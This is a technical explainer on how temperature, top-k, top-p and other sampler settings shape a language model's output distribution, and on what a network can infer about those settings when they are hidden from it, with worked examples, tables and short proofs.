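# What a language model can know about its own output distribution when its sampling settings are hidden from it

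## How a token is drawn and where the settings act

A large language model is a computer program that continues text. Its main component is a neural network, a mathematical function with billions of adjustable numbers that a developer has fitted to an enormous body of writing. Given the text so far, the network returns a score for every fragment that could come next. A much simpler program, the sampler, turns these scores into probabilities and uses them to draw a fragment at random. The sampler's settings, the best known of which is temperature, affect this draw, but the network never receives them.

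This arrangement limits what a model can know about itself. If someone asks a model how often it would give the same answer to the same question in a hundred tries, a correct reply would have to describe the model's output distribution, which is the probability that the network and sampler together produce each possible output. The network supplies the scores behind those probabilities, and the sampler then reshapes them. An operator can change the sampler's settings between two requests without changing the text the network reads. So it is unclear how much the network could know about the probabilities of its own outputs, or even whether "its own output distribution" refers to one definite thing. Both questions depend on how the model generates a single token.

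### From text to logits

Before the network runs, a program cuts the text into tokens, numbered fragments that may be a whole word, part of a word or a punctuation mark. A typical vocabulary has about 200,000 tokens, according to Together AI, a company that hosts language models for developers. Camuffo, Gambardella and colleagues (2026) describe the next stages in *Variance-Aware LLM Annotation for Strategy Research*. The network converts each token number into a long list of numbers, adds information about the token's position, and passes the lists through a stack of layers that combine information from across the text. A final layer returns one number, called a logit, for each token in the vocabulary.

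Suppose the text is "The train this morning was" and the vocabulary holds only three tokens, "late", "full" and "empty". The network returns the logits 1.79, 1.10 and 0 for them. Only the differences between the logits matter, since adding the same amount to all three would leave every later result unchanged. The sampler carries out the rest of the step.

### Temperature and softmax

The sampler first divides every logit by the temperature, T, a positive number. It then applies the softmax function, which raises the constant e to the power of each result and divides by the total, so that the outcomes are all positive and sum to 1. For token *i* with logit *z*, the probability is

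$$p_i(T) = \frac{e^{z_i/T}}{\sum_{j} e^{z_j/T}}$$

where the sum runs over the whole vocabulary. At T = 1 the division does nothing. The three exponentials in the example are then about 6, 3 and 1, which total 10, so "late" has a probability of 0.6, "full" 0.3 and "empty" 0.1. The probabilities at T = 1, with no token discarded, make up the unmodified distribution. In Mistral AI's *Temperature*, a guide from the French model developer, this is the "original" distribution, and Together AI goes further and describes it as what the model would naturally produce from its training. The first description is safe, because it only reports the arithmetic. The second makes a claim about training, and training can itself involve other temperatures.

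Dividing by T = 0.5 doubles each logit, which squares each exponential. The values 6, 3 and 1 become 36, 9 and 1, and the probabilities become 0.78, 0.20 and 0.02. Dividing by T = 2 halves each logit, which replaces each exponential with its square root (2.45, 1.73 and 1) and brings the probabilities closer together.

| Token | Logit | T near 0 | T = 0.5 | T = 1 | T = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
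| late | 1.79 | 1.00 | 0.78 | 0.60 | 0.47 |
| full | 1.10 | 0.00 | 0.20 | 0.30 | 0.33 |
| empty | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.02 | 0.10 | 0.19 |

Temperature can also be applied without logits, by raising each unmodified probability to the power 1/T and rescaling the results so that they sum to 1. This raises the ratio between any two probabilities to the same power. If "late" is twice as probable as "full" in the unmodified distribution, it is four times as probable at T = 0.5 and about 1.4 times as probable at T = 2.

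As T falls towards 0, the probability of the token with the highest logit approaches 1. In the example, "late" already has a probability of 0.999 at T = 0.1. Setting T to exactly 0 would mean dividing by zero, so software instead takes the top token every time, which is called greedy decoding. Mistral AI illustrates the change by asking a small model, Mistral 7B, to name the best mythical creature in one word. At T = 0 the model always answers "Dragon", while at 0.2 it may also produce the token "Un", probably the start of "Unicorn".

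### Discarding tokens, and the draw

Most of the 200,000 tokens in the vocabulary make no sense at any given position, but their small probabilities can add up to a noticeable share of the total. A sampler drawing hundreds of tokens will eventually pick one of them. Two common rules cut off this tail of improbable tokens.

Top-k keeps the k most probable tokens, discards the rest, and rescales the remaining probabilities to sum to 1. With k = 2, the example loses "empty", and the probabilities of "late" and "full" become 0.67 and 0.33. The weakness, as Together AI points out, is that k stays fixed while the number of sensible continuations varies a great deal from step to step. A k of 20 keeps 17 poor candidates when only three are good, and discards 180 good ones when there are 200.

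Top-p, also known as nucleus sampling, keeps the smallest set of most probable tokens whose probabilities sum to at least p. This set is larger when many tokens are plausible than when one dominates. With p = 0.75 and the unmodified distribution, "late" alone has only 0.6. Adding "full" brings the sum to 0.9, so top-p keeps those two tokens and drops "empty".

Samplers apply these operations in different orders, which can change the result. Camuffo and colleagues apply temperature inside the softmax and truncate afterwards. The worked example in Google's developer documentation, *Content generation parameters*, uses top-p to select the candidates before applying temperature to choose among them. The order doesn't matter for top-k, because dividing the logits by a positive number doesn't change their ranking, but it can matter a lot for top-p. Suppose T = 0.5 and p = 0.75. If temperature comes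 first, "late" has a probability of 0.78, which exceeds 0.75, so it is the only candidate left and the sampler always picks it. If truncation comes first, "late" and "full" both remain, temperature changes their ratio from two to one to four to one, and the sampler picks "full" one time in five. Somebody who knew the logits, the temperature and the value of p would therefore still need to know the order of the steps to work out the next-token distribution (the probabilities from which the sampler finally draws).

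Several other interventions act after the model computes its logits. Logit bias adds a chosen amount to the logits of particular tokens. A large negative amount bans a token, and a large positive amount almost guarantees it. Repetition penalties lower the logits of tokens that have already appeared, either by a fixed amount or by more with each occurrence. Grammar constraints remove, at every step, any token that would break a required format, such as a valid line of code. Watermarking biases the draw using a secret key, so that someone with the key can later detect statistically that a model produced the text.

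Finally, the sampler draws a token. A standard method is to lay the probabilities end to end along a line from 0 to 1, generate a random number in that range, and pick the token whose segment contains it. In the unmodified distribution, "late" covers 0 to 0.6, "full" covers 0.6 to 0.9, and "empty" covers the rest. If the random number is 0.7, the sampler picks "full". Changing only the temperature, to T = 0.5, extends "late" to 0.78, so the sampler picks "late" for the same random number.

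A developer can fix the seed, the starting value of the random number generator, to get the same random numbers again, but Google promises only a best effort at repeating a response. According to Together AI, hardware and the grouping of simultaneous requests affect the order in which a machine adds up its numbers, so the same call can return slightly different logits. Greedy decoding can still vary, because a tiny change in the logits can reverse the order of two nearly tied tokens.

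### What returns to the network

The sampler appends the chosen token to the text, and the network runs again on the longer text. If the sampler drew "full", the next input is "The train this morning was full". The sampler passes only that token's identity back to the network, not the temperature, k, p, the final probabilities or the random number. "Full" had a probability of 0.20 at T = 0.5 and 0.33 at T = 2, but the next input is the same in both cases.

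A little notation makes the point exact. Write *x* for the text, *f* for the network, *s* for the settings and *S* for the part of the sampler that produces probabilities:

$$z = f(x), \qquad q = S(z, s), \qquad t \sim q, \qquad x' = (x, t)$$

The network *f* maps the text *x* to logits *z*. The sampler *S* maps the logits and the settings to the next-token distribution *q* and draws a token *t* from it. The new text *x′* is *x* with *t* appended. Only the sampler takes the settings as input.

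At the first token of a reply, *x* is just the prompt. Two requests with the same prompt, one at T = 0.2 and the other at T = 1.5, therefore give the network identical inputs. The network computes the same intermediate values and logits for both, apart from small numerical variations from hardware that do not depend on the settings. A researcher who recorded all of this activity could not tell from it which request was which, and no amount of training could make the network distinguish them.

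Reasoning models, which now handle most difficult work, produce a long stretch of working before they answer, so the first token they generate is not the first word a user sees. OpenAI says that this working can run from a few hundred tokens to tens of thousands, and that these tokens take up room in the text the network reads. The sampler draws them by the same procedure it uses for the answer. The strict identity between settings therefore holds at the first token of the working, and by the time the visible answer begins, the text may already contain thousands of sampled tokens.

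Those choices can provide evidence about the settings. "Empty" is about nine times as probable at T = 2 as at T = 0.5, so to a reader who knows the unmodified probabilities, its appearance is weak evidence for the higher temperature. The network gets this evidence only through the text. Practical systems also store intermediate results from earlier positions so that the network doesn't have to recompute them, but these results add no information about the settings beyond what the text provides, because the network computed them from that text.

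An operator can type the temperature into the prompt, but nothing in the generation step ensures that the stated value matches the sampler's setting.

### Who chooses the settings

For most of the history of commercial language models, the sampling settings were chosen by outside developers, who build applications that send requests to a company's model over the internet. Each request could carry its own temperature, top-k and top-p. Together AI suggests a temperature of 0 for extracting facts from documents, 0.1 to 0.3 for computer code, 0.7 with a top-p of 0.9 for general chat, and 0.9 to 1.1 with a top-p of 0.95 for creative writing. The same network could therefore run at a temperature of 0 in one application and 1.1 in another. Developers who sent no values got the provider's defaults. AWS's *Request and Response* lists the defaults for Claude models on Amazon's cloud service, which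 included a top-p of 0.999 and no top-k.

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have since removed much of this choice from their newer models. Google began by strongly recommending, in its *Gemini 3 developer guide*, that developers leave the temperature at its default of 1.0. Google says that it optimised the models' reasoning for that value and that a lower one may cause looping or worse results in mathematics. This advice reverses the older habit of turning the temperature down for exact work.

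Google began enforcing this advice with Gemini 3.6 Flash and Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite by ignoring any temperature, top-k or top-p that a developer sends. It has announced that future generations will return an error instead. The migration steps in Google's *What's new in Gemini 3.8 Flash* also include removing all three settings. Google worded the change to cover every later Gemini release, which would include Gemini 4 Argon, the larger model it made generally available in October 2026.

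These models still have sampling settings. Google's *Gemini 3.6 Flash* defaults to a temperature of 1.0, a top-p of 0.95 and a top-k of 64, and since the service ignores other values, its sampler presumably uses these. Even at a temperature of 1.0, users do not quite get the unmodified distribution, because a top-p of 0.95 can discard up to 5 per cent of the probability at a step, and a top-k of 64 can discard more when many continuations are plausible.

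Because Gemini 3.6 Flash ignores the temperature setting without returning an error, a developer who sends a temperature of 0 may go on believing that the application runs at 0. If the developer also writes that figure into the prompt, the prompt will contain a false statement about the model's sampler.

In *Using GPT-6*, OpenAI tells developers to remove temperature and top-p from a request unless they have set "reasoning effort", which controls how much reasoning the model does before it answers, to "none". GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna accept "none", so developers can still use the settings on those models if they turn reasoning off. GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol do not accept it, so developers have no supported way to set their temperature. OpenAI says the later GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol also reject "none", so the same is true of them if the rule carries over. When reasoning is on, developers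 must also remove the options that return token probabilities, which would have given them a direct view of the distribution.

The evidence on Anthropic's models is partly second-hand. Anthropic documented the first restriction in 2025, when requests to Claude Sonnet 4.5 could set temperature or top-p but not both. OpenRouter, a service that passes requests on to many companies' models, lists all three settings as removed in Claude Opus 4.7. In *What's new in Claude Sonnet 5*, the software developer Simon Willison reports, based on Anthropic's notes for developers, that Sonnet 5 doesn't support them either.

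Unlike temperature, some of the controls that providers now promote reach the network. Google recommends that developers who want more predictable output write explicit rules into the system instruction, a text placed before the conversation that the network reads like any other text. OpenAI's reasoning effort setting seems to reach the network as text too. OpenAI advises developers to keep the effort level constant across requests if they want to preserve the beginning of the prompt for caching, which reuses work the network has already done on the same opening text. This advice makes sense if the effort level is part of that text. Changing the temperature doesn't affect this cache, because temperature acts only after the network has finished its computation.

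Developers of open-weight models publish the network for anyone to download, and whoever runs it still controls the sampler. For example, the hosting company EmpirioLabs offers Google's Gemma 4 26B with a default temperature of 1.0 and a default top-p of 0.95, and lets callers choose any temperature from 0 to 2. Most open reasoning models come with recommended settings. Together AI warns that performance drops noticeably when users override them, but users are free to do so. One person can run the downloaded network greedily and another can run it at a temperature of 1.5, and for the same prompt the two copies will compute the same first set of logits.

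## What can be known about the next token without the settings

The next-token distribution depends on the logits and on the sampling settings, and the network has only the logits. A claim about the distribution therefore follows from the logits alone only if it is true under every combination of settings that the operator might have chosen. If even one possible setting makes the claim false, a person who knew every logit exactly could still be wrong in asserting it. In the notation *q* = *S*(*z*, *s*), the logits settle a claim *C* when

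$$C\big(S(z,s)\big)\ \text{is true for every } s \in \mathcal{S}$$

where 𝒮 is the set of settings the operator might be using.

The claim that "late" has a probability of 0.6 fails this test, because the probability is 0.78 at T = 0.5 and 0.47 at T = 2. The claim that "late" is more probable than "full" passes if only the temperature can vary, but fails if the operator can also adjust individual logits. The test assumes that the logits are fully known, but experiments are needed to determine whether a model can report anything about its own logits.

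### When only the temperature varies

The effect of temperature is easiest to see in log-odds. The log-odds of one token against another are the natural logarithm of the ratio of their probabilities. Both probabilities in the softmax formula have the same denominator, so it cancels, and what remains is

$$\ln\frac{q_i}{q_j} = \frac{z_i - z_j}{T}$$

Temperature only divides every log-odds by the same positive number, so the ranking of the tokens is the same at every positive temperature. Keeling and Street (2024) also show this in *On the attribution of confidence to large language models*.

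A second fact follows by arithmetic. Dividing one log-odds by another cancels T altogether:

$$\frac{\ln(q_i/q_j)}{\ln(q_k/q_l)} = \frac{z_i - z_j}{z_k - z_l}$$

In the train example, the log-odds of "late" against "full" are ln 2, or 0.69, and those of "full" against "empty" are ln 3, or 1.10. The first is 63 per cent of the second. Both double at T = 0.5 and halve at T = 2, so this ratio stays the same. The logits therefore determine the ratios between log-odds, but not their sizes when the temperature is unknown. The one exception is a tie, since two equal logits give equal probabilities at any positive temperature.

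Some loose numerical bounds also hold. With three tokens and none discarded, at any temperature "late" has more than a third of the probability, because it ranks first, and "full" has no more than about 0.34 (arithmetic). In a vocabulary of 200,000 tokens, the same reasoning guarantees the top token only 1/200,000 of the probability, which is too loose a bound to be useful.

A single further number would supply the missing scale. Naseh, Krishna and colleagues (2023), in *Stealing the Decoding Algorithms of Language Models*, turned this into an attack on companies that keep their settings secret. They rearranged the log-odds formula to isolate the temperature:

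$$T = \frac{\ln(p_i/p_j)}{\ln(q_i/q_j)}$$

Here *p* is the unmodified distribution and *q* is the next-token distribution. The attacker needs the unmodified probabilities of the top two tokens. Some services used to return these, and an attacker can otherwise approximate them by running the same base model. The attacker then sends one prompt many times and counts the tokens returned. If "late" appeared four times as often as "full" when the unmodified odds were two to one, the temperature would be ln 2 divided by ln 4, or 0.5. The attack recovered settings accurately on GPT-2, GPT-Neo and four versions of GPT-3, and cost between $0.80 and $40 for each GPT-3 version. Naseh and colleagues ran it against samplers they had set up themselves, so they demonstrated the method but did not steal settings from a working product.

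The network has the first ingredient of that formula but lacks the second, because it receives one token per position while the attacker collects thousands. Over a long reply, though, these single draws together provide evidence about the temperature. *Estimating Text Temperature with Language Models* (Mikhaylovskiy, 2026) estimates the temperature of a finished text by finding the value at which a given model would have been most likely to produce it. The amount of text needed depends on how uncertain the model was, because positions where one token is nearly certain provide almost no evidence. By direct calculation, if each position offered two options with unmodified probabilities of 0.7 and 0.3, it would take about 53 positions on average to move from even odds to twenty to one in favour of T = 0.5 over T = 1.

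The estimate also depends on the model used to measure it. Using Qwen3 14B, Mikhaylovskiy measured temperatures close to 1 for most popular text collections, 1.1 for jokes and 0.9 for Python code. A value of 1.1 can therefore come from the kind of text rather than from a sampler's settings.

### When top-k and top-p vary

If the temperature is known and only the truncation is hidden, the odds between any two surviving tokens don't change, because top-k and top-p raise every surviving token's probability by the same factor. At T = 1, "late" is twice as probable as "full" whether or not the sampler has discarded "empty".

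Truncation never removes the most probable token, because top-k keeps at least one token and the smallest set that reaches a total of *p* has to start with the most probable one. It also never lowers the probability of a token it keeps, so "late" has a probability of at least 0.6 at T = 1, whatever the values of k and p. The sampler can keep one, two or three tokens, which gives "late" a probability of 1, 0.67 or 0.6 (arithmetic). The logits alone do not determine whether any other token is kept, so "empty" may have a probability of 0.1 or 0.

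If the temperature is hidden as well, the model cannot know the odds among the surviving tokens, because temperature changes them. It can still know how the survivors rank and that the top token is among them. Naseh and colleagues prove that their formula still holds when temperature is combined with top-k, top-p or both, because the rescaling after truncation cancels out of every ratio. The proportions between the survivors' log-odds therefore also stay fixed, although they are informative only if at least three tokens are left.

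Outside knowledge of the allowed settings can put bounds on some probabilities. *AI-Based Measurement of Innovation* (2025) gives the usual temperature range as 0 to 2 and notes that Claude models had a maximum of 1. The top token's probability rises as the temperature falls, so a maximum of 1 keeps it from dropping below its unmodified value. "Late" would then have a probability of at least 0.6 under any permitted temperature and any truncation. This guarantee depends on the provider's limit, which can't be learned from the logits, and would not hold if someone ran the same network without that limit.

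### When the operator can change individual logits

Unlike temperature and truncation, which treat tokens according to their rank, logit bias singles out particular tokens and can change the ranking. If an operator adds 1 to the logit of "full", that logit rises from 1.10 to 2.10 and passes the logit of "late", which is 1.79. At T = 1, the probabilities work out to 0.54 for "full", 0.40 for "late" and 0.07 for "empty".

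Repetition penalties can do the same. If "late" has already appeared in the text and the sampler subtracts 1 from its logit, "full" is the most likely token at 0.48 and "late" falls to 0.36. The network's input includes the earlier "late", but not the size of the penalty or whether the sampler applies one.

A grammar constraint can remove the top token. If the required format allowed only "full" and "empty", "late" could never appear, and the other two would have probabilities of 0.75 and 0.25 after rescaling. Unlike a bias or a penalty, the constraint doesn't change the odds among the remaining tokens.

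If the bias can be any size, the logits alone put no limits on the output distribution. An operator who wants some target distribution *r* can add the bias *T* ln *r*ᵢ − *z*ᵢ to each token *i* before the division by temperature. The original logits then cancel, and the sampler draws from *r*. No operator would do this in ordinary use, because it makes the network pointless, but the possibility means that every fact in the table below depends on an assumption about what the operator has not changed.

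| What may vary | What the logits still settle | What they leave open |
|---|---|---|
| Temperature only | Ranking of all tokens; ratios between log-odds | Odds and probabilities, except for ties |
| Top-k and top-p, at a known temperature | Odds among survivors; survival of the top token and a minimum for its probability | Which other tokens survive |
| Temperature, top-k and top-p | Ranking of survivors; ratios between their log-odds; survival of the top token | Odds, probabilities, and which other tokens survive |
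| Unlimited logit bias as well | Nothing | Everything |

### Distributions that temperature leaves unchanged

A hidden temperature wouldn't matter if changing it left the model's distribution the same. This happens only when the distribution is uniform on its support, meaning that all tokens with nonzero probability are equally likely. Very few distributions meet this condition.

The proof is short, and it is arithmetic. Suppose that some temperature T other than 1 leaves the distribution *p* as it was. Temperature raises each probability to the power 1/T and divides by a common total, *c*. For every token with a positive probability, then,

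$$\frac{p_i^{1/T}}{c} = p_i \quad\Longrightarrow\quad p_i^{\,1/T-1} = c$$

The right-hand side is the same number for every token. The exponent on the left is not zero, because T is not 1, and two different positive numbers raised to the same non-zero power never give the same result. So all the probabilities are equal. Conversely, equal probabilities stay equal after any power and rescaling. The result includes the point mass, in which a single token has probability 1.

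Keeling and Street write that, for a given input, each temperature yields a unique set of output probabilities. This is true for every distribution except uniform ones. For example, if "heads" and "tails" each have a probability of 0.5, those probabilities are the same at T = 0.3 and at T = 2.

Real networks do not produce exactly fair coins, however. Softmax gives a positive probability to every token with a finite logit, so the unmodified distribution normally includes the entire vocabulary. Suppose a network gives "heads" and "tails" 0.4995 each, and 100,000 other tokens share the remaining 0.001 equally, or one part in a hundred million each. This is very close to a fair coin. Sampling at T = 2 takes the square root of each probability and then rescales the results. Before rescaling, "heads" and "tails" have 0.707 each, for a total of 1.41, and the other tokens have 0.0001 each, for a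 total of 10. After rescaling, "heads" and "tails" together have 1.41 out of 11.41, or about 12 per cent of the probability.

With the same made-up tail, the two options keep 98 per cent of the probability at T = 1.2 but only 73 per cent at T = 1.5. They remain equally likely, so the draws that land on heads or tails are still fair, but the other draws come from the tail. *Heads, Tails, and AI Fails* (2024) reports a similar failure in a real coin-flipping test, where above T = 1.5 the model returned random text with no extractable coin flip. The effect depends on the model. *UnpredictaBench* (2026) found that higher temperatures brought most models closer to a requested distribution but pushed a weaker one, OLMo-3 7B, further outside the range of valid answers.

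Truncation can make the coin fair again, but with top-p this depends on the order of the steps. A top-p of 0.95 applied before the temperature removes all the junk tokens, so the coin is perfectly fair at any temperature. Applied after a temperature of 2, it keeps about 94,000 junk tokens to reach a total probability of 0.95. A top-k of 64 works in either order and gives "heads" and "tails" a combined probability of 99.6 per cent.

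Truncation can also remove the coin's randomness. With k = 1, the sampler keeps only one side, which then has a probability of 1. A top-p of 0.4 has the same effect, because one side alone is enough to reach it. Keeling and Street observe that a top-p close to 0 almost guarantees consistent answers, so an observer would mistake the coin flip for a settled opinion. Because k = 1 turns every distribution into a point mass, only a point mass stays the same under every temperature and truncation setting (arithmetic). A model that doesn't know its settings can therefore be sure of its next-token distribution only where it has no real alternatives.

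### Aiming at 0.7

Most useful probabilities are neither certain nor evenly split. Suppose a user asks a model to answer "red" with probability 0.7 and "blue" otherwise, and the network does this perfectly at T = 1, with negligible probability on other tokens. Its log-odds for "red" against "blue" are ln(0.7/0.3), or 0.847. The sampler divides this number by the temperature, so at any other temperature the probability of "red" is no longer 0.7.

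| Temperature | Probability of "red" if the network gives 0.7 | What the network would have to give for "red" to come out at 0.7 |
|---|---|---|
| Greedy | 1.00 | No value works |
| 0.5 | 0.84 | 0.60 |
| 0.7 | 0.77 | 0.64 |
| 1 | 0.70 | 0.70 |
| 2 | 0.60 | 0.84 |

All the values in the table are calculated. At T = 0.5 the result is 0.845 before rounding, so "red" appears about 85 times in a hundred. *Continuous Autoregressive Language Models* (2025) describes a sampling method that gives an intuitive reason for this. To sample at T = 0.5, the method draws twice at T = 1 and accepts the result only if both draws agree. The probability of two reds is 0.49 and of two blues 0.09, and the method rejects mixed pairs. Requiring agreement favours the more likely token, so red's share of the accepted pairs is 0.49 out of 0.58, or 0.845.

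The correction is simple. If the sampler is going to divide the log-odds by T, the network should first multiply them by T:

$$z_{\text{red}} - z_{\text{blue}} = T \,\ln\frac{0.7}{0.3}$$

To get a final probability of 0.7 at T = 0.5, the network would have to produce log-odds of 0.424, or an unmodified probability of 0.60, which the sampler would sharpen to 0.7. At T = 2, it would have to produce log-odds of 1.69, or a probability of 0.84, which the sampler would flatten to 0.7. Greedy decoding allows no correction because it always gives one option a probability of 1.

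The network does not have the temperature T, so at the first token of a reply the difference between the two logits, *d*, is the same whatever T is. Sampling at temperature T gives log-odds of *d*/T. For two different temperatures, *d*/T₁ = *d*/T₂ only if *d* is zero, so an even split is the only target the network can hit at both.

A compromise only partly helps. If the temperature could be either 0.5 or 2, the best single choice would be an unmodified probability of about 0.67 for "red". The final probability would then be 0.81 at temperature 0.5 and 0.59 at temperature 2, which is 11 percentage points off target in both cases (arithmetic).

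Guessing the temperature helps only to the extent that the guess is accurate. If the network corrects for a guessed temperature when the true one is T, the intended log-odds are multiplied by the guess divided by T. A network trained to correct for a temperature of 0.7 but sampled at 1 would produce "red" with a probability of 0.64. Not knowing the temperature matters little if the possible range is narrow. If every operator used a temperature between 0.7 and 1, a network that made no correction would be off by at most 7 percentage points.

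Top-p adds errors that depend on the target. With p = 0.7 or below, applied at T = 1, the sampler discards "blue" and always answers "red". Google's default of 0.95 for Gemini 3.6 Flash would not change a 70 to 30 split, but if the network gave one answer a probability of 0.96 and the other 0.04, the sampler would never choose the second (arithmetic).

### When the logits themselves vary

All of this assumes that the text determines the logits, which is very nearly true. The cause of the small remaining variation was somewhat unclear until September 2025, when Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* traced most of it to server load.

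Computers store numbers with limited precision, so the order of additions can affect the result. In ordinary computer arithmetic, adding 0.1 to 10²⁰ and then subtracting 10²⁰ gives 0, because the 0.1 is lost in rounding. Subtracting 10²⁰ from itself first and then adding 0.1 gives 0.1. A server processes requests together in batches, and its software picks a different order of addition for different batch sizes. The batch size depends on how many other people are using the service, so the same request can produce different results. A common explanation instead attributed the variation to graphics processors finishing their parallel work in an unpredictable order, but Thinking Machines Lab points out that the same multiplication on the same data gives identical bits on every run.

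To measure the effect, Thinking Machines Lab asked Qwen3-235B, a large open-weight model, to "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at a temperature of 0. It got 80 different replies, which all began with the same 102 tokens. At the 103rd, 992 replies gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight gave "New York City". After the engineers replaced the relevant routines with versions that always add numbers in the same order, all 1,000 replies were identical. The better of two versions of the fix increased the time for a test load from 26 seconds to 42. The fix also works only within one type of hardware, a limit that *Accelerating the Mitigation of LLM Inference Nondeterminism Across GPU Architectures* (2026) aims to remove.

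The changes in the logits are small but not negligible. *Behavioral Consistency in Machine Learning* (2026) compared prompts run alone with the same prompts run in a batch of 50. The largest change in any token's logit averaged 0.28, and the top token changed on 1.0 per cent of prompts. For comparison, lowering the temperature from 1 to 0.7 adds 0.36 to the log-odds in the red and blue example. Because 0.28 is the average of the largest changes across the whole vocabulary, the logits of the few tokens with a real chance of appearing presumably change less in most cases.

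*Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?* (Yuan, Li and colleagues, 2025) gives an example of two tokens changing rank between runs of the same question on different configurations. In one run, "know" had a probability of 49.75 per cent and "have" had 43.91 per cent. In the other, "have" led by 46.65 to 46.64 per cent. The log-odds shifted by about 0.12 (calculated from these figures), which was enough to change the greedy choice. The runs used a 16-bit number format that is standard for these models, and the variation almost vanished when Yuan and colleagues computed in 32 bits.

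A shift of the same size would barely change the probabilities where one token dominates. *Beyond Reproducibility* (2026) found that logits vary by similar amounts whatever the token's probability, but probabilities move noticeably only when several tokens are likely candidates. This follows from the softmax formula. With two options, a small shift in the log-odds changes a probability *p* by roughly *p*(1 − *p*) times the shift. By this approximation, a shift of 0.12 moves a probability of 0.5 by 3 percentage points and one of 0.99 by about a tenth of a point.

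The facts in the table still hold for any single draw, because the sampler uses the logits the network has just computed, including any rounding errors. They are less reliable across repeated requests. For example, the claim that the top token will be the same next time holds only if its lead is larger than the numerical noise. Commercial services show this variation too. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (2025) reports that GPT-4.1's log-probabilities fluctuated around an average when it was sent the single letter "x" repeatedly over two weeks.

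Messina and Scotta (2026), in *Introducing Background Temperature to Characterise Hidden Randomness in Large Language Models*, propose describing the noise by a system's background temperature, the temperature at which an ideal, noise-free system would vary as much as the real one does at a nominal T of 0. Operators can use this number to compare providers, but it summarizes the variation without describing its cause. A true temperature gives every token some chance according to its logit, whereas rounding can change a greedy choice only when the leading tokens' logits are nearly equal. The extreme case is a model simulating a fair coin flip under greedy decoding, where the number of other requests in the batch may determine the result.

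## Why the problem grows from one token to a whole answer

People who ask what a model would say are seldom asking about a single token. If someone wants to know whether a model would call a contract enforceable, the reply might begin with "Yes", "I think so" or "Under English law", and all three openings can lead to the same verdict. The person wants to know how often each verdict comes out, whatever the wording. The answer distribution gives this: it is the probability of each possible final answer, summed over all the token sequences that lead to it. For a prompt *x* and settings *s*, the probability of answer *a* is

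$$m_s(a \mid x) = \sum_{y\,:\,\mathrm{ans}(y)=a}\ \prod_{t} q_s(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

Here *y* is a complete output, ans(*y*) is the answer it states, and *q*ₛ is the next-token distribution under the sampling settings. The product is the probability of drawing *y* one token at a time, and the sum adds these probabilities over all outputs that state the same answer.

The answer distribution depends on the network, the sampler and a rule for deciding which outputs count as the same answer. *Sample What You Say* (Arabi, Smith and Yadav, 2026) uses a parser, a small program that extracts the answer from each response and puts responses without a valid answer in a separate category. Grouping answers is easy for multiple-choice questions and harder for other tasks. *Self-Consistency via Marginal Sharpening* (Arzhantsev, Sakhi and Chopin, 2026) points out that two computer programs can implement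 the same algorithm with different names and structure. A parser that compares exact text would count them as two answers.

### A ranking that reverses

Changing the temperature can change which answer is most likely, even though it never changes which single token is most likely. Suppose the first token of a reply determines the answer. Token A has an unmodified probability of 0.40 and leads to answer X. Tokens B (0.35) and C (0.25) both lead to answer Y.

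At T = 1, Y is the more likely answer, with probability 0.60. At T = 0.5, the sampler squares the three probabilities and rescales them, which raises X from 0.40 to about 0.46. As the temperature falls further, X overtakes Y at about T = 0.38 and reaches 0.575 at T = 0.25. Greedy decoding always picks A, which makes X certain.

A is the most probable token throughout. Y leads at T = 1 only because two smaller probabilities add up to more than A's 0.40. A low temperature shrinks both of them relative to A's before they are added. Truncation can have the same effect at the same temperature. At T = 1, a top-k of 2 discards C and raises X's probability to 0.53.

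A person who knew the exact logits and which token led to which answer therefore could not tell whether X or Y was more likely without knowing the settings. In a one-step choice like this, it follows from arithmetic that one answer leads another at every temperature if its best token has a higher logit than the other's best token, its second-best has a higher logit than the other's second-best, and so on until the other answer has no tokens left. Neither answer passes that test here, because A beats B but X has no second token to compare with C.

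### Sharpening tokens and sharpening whole outputs

Sampling at T = 0.5 squares the probability of each possible next token and rescales the results, but it does not do the same to the probabilities of complete outputs. Karan and Du (2025), in *Reasoning with Sampling*, call the belief that it does a common misconception and prove it false. If it were true, anyone who knew the unmodified probabilities of all complete outputs could use the same rule to work out the answer distribution at any temperature. Raising the probability of each complete output to a power α and rescaling once at the end gives a different distribution, called the power distribution. For comparison with temperature, α is 1/T.

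A small change to the example shows how the two differ. Suppose the first token is either A (0.40) or a new token D (0.60). A still leads to X, while D is followed by B (0.583) or C (0.417), both of which lead to Y. The three complete outputs have the same probabilities as before: 0.40, 0.35 and 0.25. But at T = 0.5 the sampler first chooses between A and D, so it squares 0.40 and 0.60 and rescales them to sum to 1. The probability of X falls to 0.31, whereas in the original example it rose to 0.46.

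| Probability of X | T = 1 | T = 0.5 | T = 0.25 | T near 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Temperature at each token; one choice among A, B and C | 0.400 | 0.464 | 0.575 | 1 |
| Temperature at each token; A or D, then B or C | 0.400 | 0.308 | 0.165 | 0 |
| Power of whole outputs, with α = 1/T; either arrangement | 0.400 | 0.464 | 0.575 | 1 |

Two networks could therefore have identical answer distributions at T = 1 and give opposite answers under greedy decoding. In the second arrangement, greedy decoding also misses the most probable output, A, which has probability 0.40. It takes D and then B, a path with probability 0.35.

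The difference comes from the rescaling. Write *p*(*y*) for the unmodified probability of a complete output. The two methods give

$$\text{token by token: } \frac{p(y)^{1/T}}{\prod_t Z_t(y_{<t})} \qquad\qquad \text{whole outputs: } \frac{p(y)^{1/T}}{Z}$$

where *Z*ₜ is the total that the sampler divides by at step *t*, and *Z* is a single total over all outputs. As *Depth-Entropy Guided Sampling for Training-Free LLM Reasoning* (2026) shows, the two agree only if the product of the step totals is the same for every output. In the second arrangement at T = 0.5, the sampler divides the squared probability of the output through A by 0.52 and those of the other two by 0.267. The power distribution divides all three by 0.345.

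Karan and Du explain the gap by the order of operations. Temperature acts on a token's total probability, which already adds up everything that could follow it, while the power distribution sharpens each possible future separately and then adds. Low temperature therefore favours tokens with many weak continuations, and the power distribution favours tokens with a few strong ones. (The worked example in their paper has the same shape as the one above, although its printed probabilities sum to 0.90.)

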